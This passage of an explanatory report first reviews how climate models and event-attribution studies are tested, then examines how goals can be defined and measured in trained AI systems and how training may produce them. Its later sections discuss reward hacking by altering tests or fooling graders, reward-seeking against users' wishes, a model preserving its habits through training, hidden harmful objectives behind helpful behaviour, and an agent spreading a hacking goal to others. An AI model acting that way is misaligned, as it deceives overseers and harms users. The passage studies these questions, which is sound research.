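A hand calculation can approximate the main result of climate modelling. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of the heat that the Earth radiates, so adding more of it makes the planet take in more energy than it gives off. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo et al., 2021) estimates that doubling carbon dioxide from its 1750 level creates an imbalance, or forcing, of 3.93 ± 0.47 watts per square metre (W/m²). The paper is a chapter in the latest full assessment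 of physical climate science by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

A warmer planet radiates more heat, so the surface warms until the imbalance has closed. If nothing except temperature changed, the IPCC puts the extra radiation at about 3.2 W/m² for each degree of warming. Dividing the forcing by this number gives the warming without feedbacks:

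ΔT = 3.93 / 3.2 ≈ 1.2°C

Other things do change, however. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. Changes in clouds also add to the warming on balance. Forster and colleagues estimate that, after all these feedbacks, each degree of warming sends only 1.16 W/m² more to space:

ΔT = 3.93 / 1.16 ≈ 3.4°C

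Feedbacks therefore almost triple the warming. The IPCC's best estimate is slightly lower, at 3°C (likely range 2.5°C to 4°C), because it also draws on recorded temperatures and evidence about ancient climates.

Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty in this calculation. Their feedback is about 0.42 W/m² per degree, but the IPCC's very likely range runs from −0.10 to 0.94. With everything else unchanged, the low end would raise the 1.16 in the denominator to 1.68 and give 2.3°C of warming. The high end would reduce it to 0.64 and give 6.1°C. The known physics establishes the direction and rough size of the effect, but the calculated warming more than doubles from one end of the range for this one approximated process to the other.

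More realistic clouds have not always improved climate models' forecasts. Before the IPCC's 2021 assessment, modellers corrected errors in clouds outside the tropics to match satellite observations more closely. According to Forster and colleagues, these corrections seem to have made some models more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and some of the most sensitive models are less consistent with recent warming and ancient climates. The IPCC therefore based its assessed range of future warming on several kinds of evidence instead of directly on the spread of the models.

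### The Pinatubo forecast

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and sent millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas formed a haze of droplets that reflected sunlight. James Hansen's group at NASA used data presented at a meeting that September to estimate that the haze would have about 1.7 times the effect of the haze from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. They put this estimate into the early-1980s model described above, which they had already used to forecast greenhouse warming.

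*Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin in late 1991 and peak in late 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news report in *Science*, gave the predicted cooling as about half a degree. While the haze was still in the stratosphere, The Christian Science Monitor reported that Hansen called the eruption "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate.

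Measured surface cooling reached 0.5°C between September and November 1992, close to the forecast in size and timing. Parker, Wilson and colleagues also found cooling of up to 0.5°C in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures*, but placed it in the middle of the year. Record warmth did return, and 1998 became the warmest year measured up to then.

The model's errors are also informative. On average, the model cooled somewhat more than the real surface. It also missed two mild winters, in early 1992 and early 1993, when Asia and North America were warm and the global average was about 0.4°C above the simulation. Parker and colleagues attribute the warmth to changes in atmospheric circulation. Hansen's team had warned that the model's coarse grid and one or two stratospheric layers would limit its simulation of winds. In the stratosphere, where the haze absorbs heat, the simulated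 warming ended too soon. The team traced this to an input, the assumed size of the droplets. They had assumed that the droplets would shrink within months, as measurements at one site had shown after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's droplets grew for about a year.

Pinatubo was a good test because the disturbance was sudden, large and measurable, and the team published its forecast before the cooling peaked. However, *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* notes that the short-term response to volcanic haze depends only weakly on a model's equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The haze clears within a few years, long before the oceans have adjusted. Models with sensitivities of 2°C and 4°C could therefore have made similar forecasts, so Pinatubo supports the calculation of radiation and short-term cooling much more than it supports a sensitivity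 of 3°C.

### Projections since 1970

Forecasts of long-term warming take decades to test, and the earliest are now old enough. Hausfather and colleagues collected 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 and compared each with global temperatures from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

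A projection can be wrong because the model's physics is wrong or because the modellers misjudged future emissions, and only the first is a fault in the climate model. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing, and on this measure 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no improvement on assuming that temperatures would not change. The average score was 0.69, whether they compared warming directly or per unit of forcing.

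The best-known case is the projection that Hansen's group published in 1988. Its middle scenario, which they had called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in the scenario rose 27% faster than it did in reality, largely because methane and industrial gases called halocarbons increased less than expected. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves roughly a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing. This excess is within the uncertainty of the observations, so the projection passes the second test.

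Some early successes came from errors that cancelled. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time oceans take to absorb heat, so they projected too much warming for a given forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell had one of the best scores on temperature, 0.91, but scored only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing and was one of the three that failed this second test.

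The second test is also fairly lenient, because the forcing of past decades is uncertain. One projection that passed, from the IPCC's 2001 report, has a score between −0.13 and 0.98. The evidence is still strong overall. When modellers made the first of these projections, the world had warmed little in recent years and many scientists thought it had been cooling, so extending the recent trend would have given the wrong answer.

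### Trends that the models miss

The planet's average temperature is one of the easier things to predict, because many local errors cancel. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well models reproduce 27 features of recent climate change. They list ten successes, including global temperature and the amount of water vapour in the air. In seven others, the models get the direction right but the size or something else wrong. Six are outright discrepancies, and the remaining four are uncertain.

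One of the most prominent discrepancies is in the tropical Pacific, where most models simulate a shrinking temperature difference between the western and eastern sides since 1979, but the observed difference has grown. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as large as the central observed estimate. *Climate models fail to capture strengthening wintertime North Atlantic jet* reports a similar discrepancy in the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, which strengthened more between 1951 and 2020 than in any of 303 simulations. Only four of them produced even half the observed increase. In dry regions, models simulate rising humidity near the ground, but measurements show no rise on average.

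A mismatch does not always mean that the model is wrong. Researchers once reported that severe winter cold was becoming more common in the northern hemisphere, contrary to the models. The apparent increase disappeared when others accounted for changes in which places had measurements. Agreement can also mislead. One earlier generation of models matched the loss of Arctic sea ice only in simulations that warmed the planet more than it had actually warmed. Simpson and colleagues add that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that researchers who check enough regions and variables will find some discrepancies by chance.

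### Attributing a single event

After a heatwave or flood, people often ask whether climate change caused it. Scientists usually answer a narrower question about how much climate change altered the probability of an event at least that severe. They estimate its probability in today's climate, p1, and in a climate without human influence, p0. Suppose p1 is 0.04 per year and p0 is 0.01. Then

risk ratio = p1 / p0 = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4

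attributable fraction = 1 − p0 / p1 = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

Human influence has made the event four times as likely. In a hundred years of today's climate it would happen about four times on average, compared with once without human influence, so three of the four events are attributable to that influence. The fraction cannot be used to identify which three, and it does not mean that emissions supplied 75% of the heat in any one of them.

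Records can help to estimate p1, but nobody has observed the present-day world without human emissions. To estimate p0, researchers can extend statistical trends backwards or run a climate model with the human influence removed. They cannot check either estimate directly, so they first check whether each model can simulate the present.

If each summer's highest temperature follows a bell curve, and warming has shifted the curve up by 1°C without changing its width, the probabilities above imply a standard deviation, or typical year-to-year variation, of about 1.74°C. The table shows how wrong the results for the same temperature threshold can be if a model has the right warming but half or twice the real variation.

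| Standard deviation (°C) | p1 | p0 | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 (too small) | 0.0002 | 0.000002 | about 140 | 0.99 |
| 1.74 (correct) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3.47 (too large) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 0.36 |

World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes studies within days or weeks of an event, screens models for this kind of error. According to *Extreme Event Attribution*, an online summary of the group's method, the researchers first define the event, then estimate from records how rare it is and how its probability has changed. Next they test the models, keep only those with a realistic average climate and realistic variability, and use them to compare the two probabilities.

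Whether a model passes also depends on which feature researchers check. *The role of atmospheric circulation changes* (Noest, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment that grades models as satisfactory, unsatisfactory or inadequate. The assessment rated a British model, HadGEM3, unsatisfactory on how often stationary high-pressure systems settle over Europe in summer, but the model did particularly well on the broader pattern of winds over the continent.

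A model can also pass a check of the present climate but be wrong about how that climate has changed. Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues (2023), in *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated*, found that the hottest summer temperatures in western Europe rose by 3.4°C for each degree of global warming between 1950 and 2022. Only 4 of 273 simulations had a larger trend. About 0.8°C of the 3.4°C came from changes in circulation, mainly more frequent southerly winds, and none of the 170 simulations they could analyse for this effect matched it. All 170 had a realistic average frequency of southerly winds, but only one roughly reproduced the increase in frequency.

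Noest and colleagues repeated the summer analysis with data to 2023 and got a similar figure, 3.3°C. In the two models they examined, some simulations came close to the observed trend, but the averages were too low. Vautard and colleagues could not tell whether the models respond too weakly to greenhouse gases and other outside influences or underestimate slow natural swings in the climate. Too weak a response would tend to make an attribution study understate the human contribution, while underestimated natural swings may make it overstate that contribution, as in the top row of the table.

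### Fitted models in a different climate

Some events, such as wildfires, are too complicated for global climate models to simulate directly, so researchers have begun to use machine learning for them. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested this approach on records of 17,910 fire days in California from 2003 to 2020. They trained five types of machine-learning model to predict whether a fire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day, which happened 380 times. Then they reran the models on the same days, with temperature and dryness altered to match either the cooler pre-industrial climate or a much hotter one at the end of this century.

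The five models did about equally well on the usual measure. Given one day with extreme growth and one without, each ranked the extreme day higher 86% to 89% of the time. But for 41.84% of the extreme days, the models disagreed on whether climate change had made extreme growth more or less likely. The data tested their accuracy over many days but did not closely constrain the probability for any single day. Their estimates were much closer when averaged over all the days, with risk ratios between 1.22 and 1.40.

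Chou and colleagues also created artificial data for which they knew the true answer. The median error in the overall risk ratio was about 3% for the pre-industrial climate and about 17% for the hot future. The gap between predicted and actual fire frequency grew more than eightfold between the two climates. In the pre-industrial climate, this gap was also a good guide to which models gave accurate risk ratios (a correlation of 0.87). In the hot climate the correlation fell to 0.23, so researchers would have been much less able to pick the better model there, where the choice mattered more.

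It makes sense that the results differ between the two climates, because pre-industrial conditions overlap heavily with days in the training data, whereas many days at the end of the century would be hotter than almost anything in it. The models had already become less reliable on the hottest days of the real record. A pattern fitted to data, such as the one for throws of a ball on Earth, may not hold outside the range of that data. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend using machine learning for attribution only when the two climates are similar enough, and preferring averages across many events to an estimate for a single event.

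### How far attribution can be trusted

In July 2026 the US National Academies published their first assessment of event attribution since 2016. *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), the announcement of its findings, reports the highest confidence in results on extreme heat and cold, and on heavy rain over large areas. These events depend closely on a warmer atmosphere, which the models simulate well. Confidence is lowest for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which are too small for most global models, and for events in places with short or patchy records.

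Scientists can be more confident in general findings about a type of event than in findings about one example of it. Eos' *We're Getting Better at Knowing When Climate Change Is to Blame* reports significant advances in research on tropical cyclones, but still low confidence in attributing a specific hurricane to climate change. Confidence is also low for specific wildfires, because they have many causes besides the weather. The National Academies want higher-resolution models and more studies that apply several methods to the same event.

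Part of the demand for these studies comes from dozens of lawsuits seeking damages from fossil fuel and energy companies. Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accused the National Academies' project of advocating for such lawsuits. Chou and colleagues warn more specifically that when equally accurate machine learning models disagree about a single fire, each side in a lawsuit can present the one that suits its case. Combining several models does not solve the problem if the parties choose which ones to combine.

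## What counts as a goal in a trained system

A model of goal formation needs a measurable quantity to predict, comparable to the strength of a muscle contraction in pharmacology or temperature in climate science. So far, this report has roughly defined a goal as an outcome that a system tends to bring about across varied situations. That definition was enough for the CoinRun agent, but it does not settle whether a thermostat has a goal, or whether having one depends on what a system does or on what happens inside it. Philosophers and AI researchers have more exact definitions, but these conflict even on simple cases.

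### Goals as patterns in choices

One approach looks only at choices. A system has goals to the extent that giving each outcome a score accounts for what it chooses. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, use a version called Boltzmann rationality:

P(A over B) = σ(score A − score B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

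Observations can contradict this rule. Suppose a system chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. A's score is then 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, so A's is 2 higher than C's and the system should choose A over C 88% of the time. If it does so only half the time, no set of scores fits its choices. The rule also needs only 24 scores to cover all 276 pairs of 24 outcomes. Brown and Young ran small maze agents 100 times on each pair of objects. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

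### Goals as useful attributions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different kind of definition in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981), which compares three ways of predicting what an object will do. An observer can apply the laws of physics to its parts, assume that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock, or take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. Taking this stance means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. For Dennett, any system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

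This definition includes beliefs, which a list of scores leaves out. Someone who wants milk may walk to a shop that closed an hour ago. Scores based on that choice alone would suggest that the person likes closed shops. An observer taking the intentional stance would instead attribute to them a desire for milk and a false belief about opening hours.

An obvious objection is that the strategy works on anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett replies that attributing this desire to the lectern adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would not move. In chess, a player often has dozens of legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, so assuming that the player wants to win rules out most of them.

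Dennett also denies that desires depend only on an observer's interpretation. He imagines Martians who can use physics to predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes in placing an order for 500 shares. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. However, he accepts that two attributions of desire may sometimes predict a person's behaviour about equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which desire the person has. In such a case, a model of goal formation could not be right or wrong about which goal was present.

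### Goals as internal states

Other definitions require something specific inside the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Similarly, training can optimise a network to label images correctly without the network itself being an optimiser.

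Training could also produce a network that does run such a search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. Its internal objective may differ from the objective developers used in training, and from its "behavioral objective", the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions. Only an optimiser has an internal objective, but every object has a behavioural objective, even if it is only to behave exactly as it does.

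*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes a broader account based on propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is the case. The aim is to work out a system's attitudes from its mechanisms and behaviour. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A network might also represent a dangerous event as something to bring about or as something that has happened. To distinguish wanting from believing, Chalmers cites the traditional principle that, roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true.

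The long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's record might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. On this account, a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and guides action towards it, whether or not the system searches through plans.

### Four difficult cases

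A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on below that temperature and off above it. Assigning each temperature a score, with the highest at 20°C, describes this behaviour well. Dennett allows that the thermostat has a few belief-like and desire-like states, but only as a degenerate case. The same device could control the water level in a tank if connected differently, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter standard. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so attributing goals to it adds nothing to the explanation. Chalmers is more permissive and thinks a thermostat plausibly has a goal in a generalised sense that does not require a mind. The thermostat is still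 not an optimiser, because it only compares two numbers and flips a switch.

Programmers have built tables that list a strong move for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, though a table for the whole game would be too large to store. The moves in such a table fit a ranking of wins above draws and draws above losses, and an opponent would do well to assume that the table is trying to win. But the search for those moves took place when programmers computed them in advance, so the table has no goal by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which classifies a system as an optimiser by its internal structure and not its outputs.

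However, systems on either side of this boundary can differ very little. Suppose the table stores the eventual result of each position instead of a move, and a short program picks the move that leads to the best result. The program could play the same moves as the original table, but it arguably counts as an optimiser because it compares options by an explicit score.

Systems that behave alike in ordinary play can respond differently when circumstances change. If someone enters a new winning condition, a program that plans ahead can pursue it immediately, but a table of moves will keep giving the same moves as before. Psychologists distinguish goals from habits in a similar way. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe experiments in which a rat learns the way to water in a maze and the experimenters then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after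 very little retraining, this is taken as evidence that it represents a goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a similar test.

When a language model plays a character, it is unclear whether the goals it expresses belong to the model or to the character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the model plus the procedure for drawing words from it, from the characters it can generate. If a user asks a chatbot to speak as a ruthless executive, both behavioural definitions attribute ruthless goals to the character while the role lasts. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats a chatbot's stated desire for self-preservation as "mere" role play. But according to the 2023 paper, the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once the chatbot can send emails or otherwise affect the world.

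Examining the network's internals would not easily settle whether it has the executive's goal. The network may represent what the executive wants, and this representation may steer its output, as a goal would. But the representation could equally be a belief about a fictional person. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether chatbots' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. A model of goal formation would have to specify whether it predicts the network's behaviour under any prompt or only the behaviour of the assistant character that developers have trained it to play.

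Some systems also take on goals from their circumstances. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent supplied hundreds of others with the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they adopted it. Training had presumably given them a readiness to adopt goals, rather than this particular goal.

Preferences that change with context can make a consistent system look incoherent. Suppose a system ranks three outcomes in the order A, B, C in one context, B, C, A in a second, and C, A, B in a third. The contexts are equally common, and the system almost always follows the ranking for the context it is in.

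| Context | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Third | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All combined | 67% | 67% | 33% |

From the first two combined figures, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the system will choose A over C 80% of the time. The actual figure is 33%, so no single set of scores fits, even though the system is perfectly orderly within each context. Researchers can fix this by fitting separate scores for each context, but they have to limit the number of contexts. If every situation counts as its own context, the scores can fit any behaviour and so predict nothing.

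The internal definitions face the same difficulty, because a state that guides action in one context may have no effect in another. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that examining internal states cannot by itself establish what a model believes, wants or intends. They recommend varying the model's training, prompts, available tools and conversation history, and observing what it does each time.

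### Which definition gives something to measure

Scores for outcomes come closest to a usable endpoint. Researchers can estimate them from repeated trials, attach a margin of error and predict them before a test. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. This is a minor limitation, since Abel and Ho note that standard utility theory leaves the zero and unit of a utility scale arbitrary, and the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales also have an arbitrary zero and unit.

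Interpreting the scores is harder, because an agent that reaches the cheese in 60% of trials may have only a weak goal of reaching it or may be bad at mazes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a partial remedy by Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what an agent can do and then compare its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could achieve.

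The scores also depend on how the experimenter describes the outcomes. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each extra condition defines a new goal, and the same observations may fit several of them. An experimenter who scored the CoinRun agent only for goals involving objects would have missed its tendency to move right. A score is well defined once someone has specified the set-up, but researchers would still have to show that different tests of a model's goals agree, as thermometers of different designs agree about the temperature of a room.

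Dennett's definition does not include a numerical measure. MacDermott and colleagues proposed one in 2024, based on how well an agent's decisions can be predicted by assuming that it maximises a given quantity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that this measure cannot always distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that has no opportunity to pursue it. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so the measure is zero even if the mouse is searching hard. With two mice that respond to each other, the amount of calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

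That conclusion may be less damaging than it sounds. The constants in receptor theory also come from fitting a model to data from a tissue, and they are useful when they predict the results of new experiments. Dennett would add that how well an attribution predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

The internal definitions are the most attractive for safety. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with harmful internal objectives may still behave helpfully because doing so serves those objectives, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable. But internal goals are the hardest to measure. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a network's activity. Training one requires examples where they already know the right answer. They have such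 examples for the positions of pieces on a game board but not for goals, and Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested a crude version of the idea by training up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that its goal leaves no common signature. The result is weak evidence about large models because the networks were tiny, the goals were just two ways of sorting points, and they did not examine the networks' activity. They also acknowledge that the classifier may have been the wrong kind.

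### Whether "goal" names one kind of thing

These difficulties might mean that trained networks contain nothing that matches the word "goal". The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* contrasts goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct cause of behaviour, with goal reductionism. On the reductionist view, a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts activate, and people summarise some of the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. The essay argues that training is unlikely to produce a separate "goal slot" whose contents could be swapped without changing the rest of the system. Such flexibility would require the network to keep information that is useless for its current task, and networks usually perform better when they specialise.

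The essay adds that even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. In its example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose plans and a classifier to estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With few proposals, the result depends mostly on what the language model tends to suggest. With an enormous number, the chosen plan might be to clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. The essay concludes that the inner objective is not the system's true goal. Hubinger and colleagues could answer that the objective was always a low score from the classifier, which endless cleaning achieves. Even so, predicting the plan would also require knowing the range of proposals and how many the system compares. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary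 or sufficient for coherent objectives.

In people, wanting something usually involves several features together. A list cited by Friedman and Duede includes acting to get it, taking pleasure in the prospect, believing that it is good, and noticing news about it. A network might have some of these features without the others, and there might then be no single answer to whether it has the goal. Even animals may reach a goal without explicitly representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and this tracking could guide a mouse to the goal without such a representation.

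The usual reply is that a variable can be useful without being fundamental. No single molecule has a temperature, and engineers used thermometers long before physicists understood heat. Chalmers takes a similar view of goals. He grants that an algorithmic explanation will often predict an AI system's behaviour better, but thinks that people may be unable to follow it and that it may miss general patterns. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, this is good evidence that it is one. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating goals as useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions hold.

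This defence works only if the variable predicts something new. Temperature is useful because a reading taken with one instrument predicts what will melt, boil or expand elsewhere. Similarly, goal scores based on choices in one set of situations would need to predict choices in others. Brown and Young's result is a modest success of this kind, for small agents and pairs of objects.

Goal reductionism does not remove the need for such predictions. The essay that defends it says that an AI's goals are easy to predict, because the system will imitate the goal-directed behaviour in its training data. But it concedes that the data can contain contradictory patterns, and that it is a major open question which of them will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Whether goals are distinct internal states or summaries of many habits, a model of goal formation would have to answer that question.

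## Accounts of how training produces goals

Researchers have tried two ways of predicting which patterns will dominate. Some describe in words what training strengthens inside a network. Others write equations for a much simpler learner and calculate what it would come to prefer. The verbal accounts apply to the largest language models but seldom yield numerical predictions, while the equations yield them mostly for hypothetical or very small systems.

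### Three verbal accounts

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a network as a collection of cognitive patterns, or computations that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make the network more likely to grab nearby rubbish. If grabbing rubbish earns a high reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuit responsible. A motivation is a more flexible pattern that favours whichever actions the network believes will bring about a certain outcome. On this account, a pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that training strengthens, and its final influence also depends on how much it had at the start.

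Motivations that lead to the same behaviour therefore receive the same reward. A wish to help the user and a wish for a high score might both lead a model to write the same correct program, and training would then strengthen whichever one produced it. The account predicts that the starting balance between them will matter a great deal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. It argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should take several related motivations just as seriously, and that these carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted its present habits to survive training would also have a reason to score well.

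Shard theory, associated with the researcher Alex Turner, holds that reward strengthens whatever computations were active when it arrived, and that these become habits or small drives ("shards") tied to similar contexts. The theory predicts that a trained system will have many such drives, that its apparent goals will shift with its surroundings, and that it need not care about reward at all. Supporters sometimes compare such systems to people, who learn from reward signals in the brain without usually pursuing the signals themselves. The comparison is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning is probably only part of how human brains learn. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) adopts a definition of context-activated patterns that draws on Turner's work. Betley argues that this vocabulary may match what training does more closely than everyday words do,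 and so help researchers predict models' behaviour.

According to the persona selection account, a base model learns to imitate many characters, which Anthropic calls personas, because pretraining requires it to predict text by and about many kinds of people. Post-training, meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow, then adjusts which of these characters' traits the assistant displays. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes the structures involved as high-level features that sit between a model's input and the features that choose each word, and adds that reward can only act on motivations that appear while the model is trying out answers. The account's distinctive prediction is that rewarding one trait should also make the traits that usually accompany it in human characters more common, even where training doesn't reward them.

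The accounts differ on a hypothetical case in which a model learns to earn reward on programming tasks by altering the tests so that its faulty programs pass, and a user then asks it for medical advice. Shard theory suggests that the advice will change little, because nothing in the conversation resembles programming tests. Persona selection suggests that the advice will become less honest, because characters who cheat at work tend to be dishonest elsewhere. The behavioural selection model makes no prediction until someone specifies which motivation produced the cheating and how much influence that motivation had before training.

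However, a supporter of any of these accounts could explain either result afterwards. A shard theorist could say the two conversations were similar because both involved a user making a request. Someone who favours persona selection could say the model had learned the character of a person who cheats only at programming. To rule out such explanations, researchers would need to measure how similar two situations are, or which traits go together, before running the experiment. The accounts could also all be partly right, because a persona may be one of the patterns that reward strengthens.

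### Why the starting point matters

The claim about starting influence is easiest to examine in a system with only a few possible actions. The research group Geodesic analysed a learner that has an adjustable number for each action and turns these numbers into probabilities. Training on average reward changes the number for action i in proportion to

πi (ri − r̄)

Here πi is the probability of the action, ri is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. If two actions each earn 1 and the learner chooses them 10% and 5% of the time, while everything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.15. Both good actions beat the average by 0.85, but the first receives an update of 0.085 and the second 0.0425. The more common action gains more probability, so it starts the next step with a larger lead. Geodesic proved that, in a continuous-time version of the model, the ratio between the probabilities of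 two equally good actions keeps growing as long as there is a worse action to replace.

Training can even reinforce a common action more than a higher-scoring one for a while. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the problems, and a hack that always fools the grader earns 1. As an illustration, a model might start with honest attempts in 20% of its answers and the hack in 2%. The average reward is then 0.18, and the rule gives honest attempts an update more than seven times as large as the hack's. But once 98% of answers are honest attempts and the rest are hacks, the average is 0.804. Honest attempts now score slightly below average, so the hack starts to spread, and the model's apparent goal depends on when developers stop training.

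Chance also affects the outcome, because training estimates each update from a limited sample of answers. In Geodesic's simulations, runs with identical starting points and rewards sometimes ended with different behaviour. A few early samples of the hack could be enough to change the result. If large models behave the same way, then for some training pipelines even a perfect model of goal formation could give only the probabilities of different goals.

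Geodesic then gave the learner hidden motives. One motive led to success both in training and outside it, while another led to success only in training. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two had identical success curves throughout training, but behaved differently in new situations. Geodesic mention an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues in which language models showed similar learning, but the experimenters had deliberately built the competing motives into those models.

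Geodesic acknowledge that these results depend partly on how the learner turns numbers into probabilities. In the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, two equally successful types keep the same ratio, so the more common type does not increase its share. Geodesic also say that their toy models do not prove that large language models behave the same way.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

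*Physics of RL* (2026), an essay from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, uses a similar approach to examine when training would produce reward-seeking. Apollo's researchers have seen models reason about their graders without being trained to, but it is not obvious that training would ever produce reward-seeking. A model can learn which actions earn a high reward without representing reward at all. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training task.

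In the toy model, every answer is either reward-seeking, meaning the AI reasoned about how to please the grader, or direct, meaning it simply tried to do the task. The skill of each type is the average reward it earns. The skill gap is the skill of reward-seeking answers minus the skill of direct ones. When the gap is positive, training makes reward-seeking more common.

Both skills improve with practice up to the same ceiling, each at a rate called its learnability. Each type of answer gets practice in proportion to how often the model produces it. If reward-seeking starts out rare, it is therefore at a disadvantage, because direct attempts get nearly all the practice. With a single type of task, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with a lead that direct attempts are slow to close, or if it improves quickly enough to overtake them.

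The third quantity is transfer, or how much a change on one type of task carries over to others. Knowing how to fix one kind of program may not help much with medical questions, but the habit of asking what the grader wants could help with both. If so, each new type of task strengthens reward-seeking everywhere, but improves direct skill mainly on that task.

A simplified calculation based on the replicator equation shows the effect. In this equation, the log-odds of reward-seeking (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a direct attempt) rise at a rate equal to the skill gap. The gap is 0.2 on every type of task and lasts for 15 units of time, until practice has brought direct skill up to the same level. Each type of task passes on a tenth of its effect on reward-seeking to each of the others, while direct skills do not transfer. With N types of task, the log-odds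 therefore rise by

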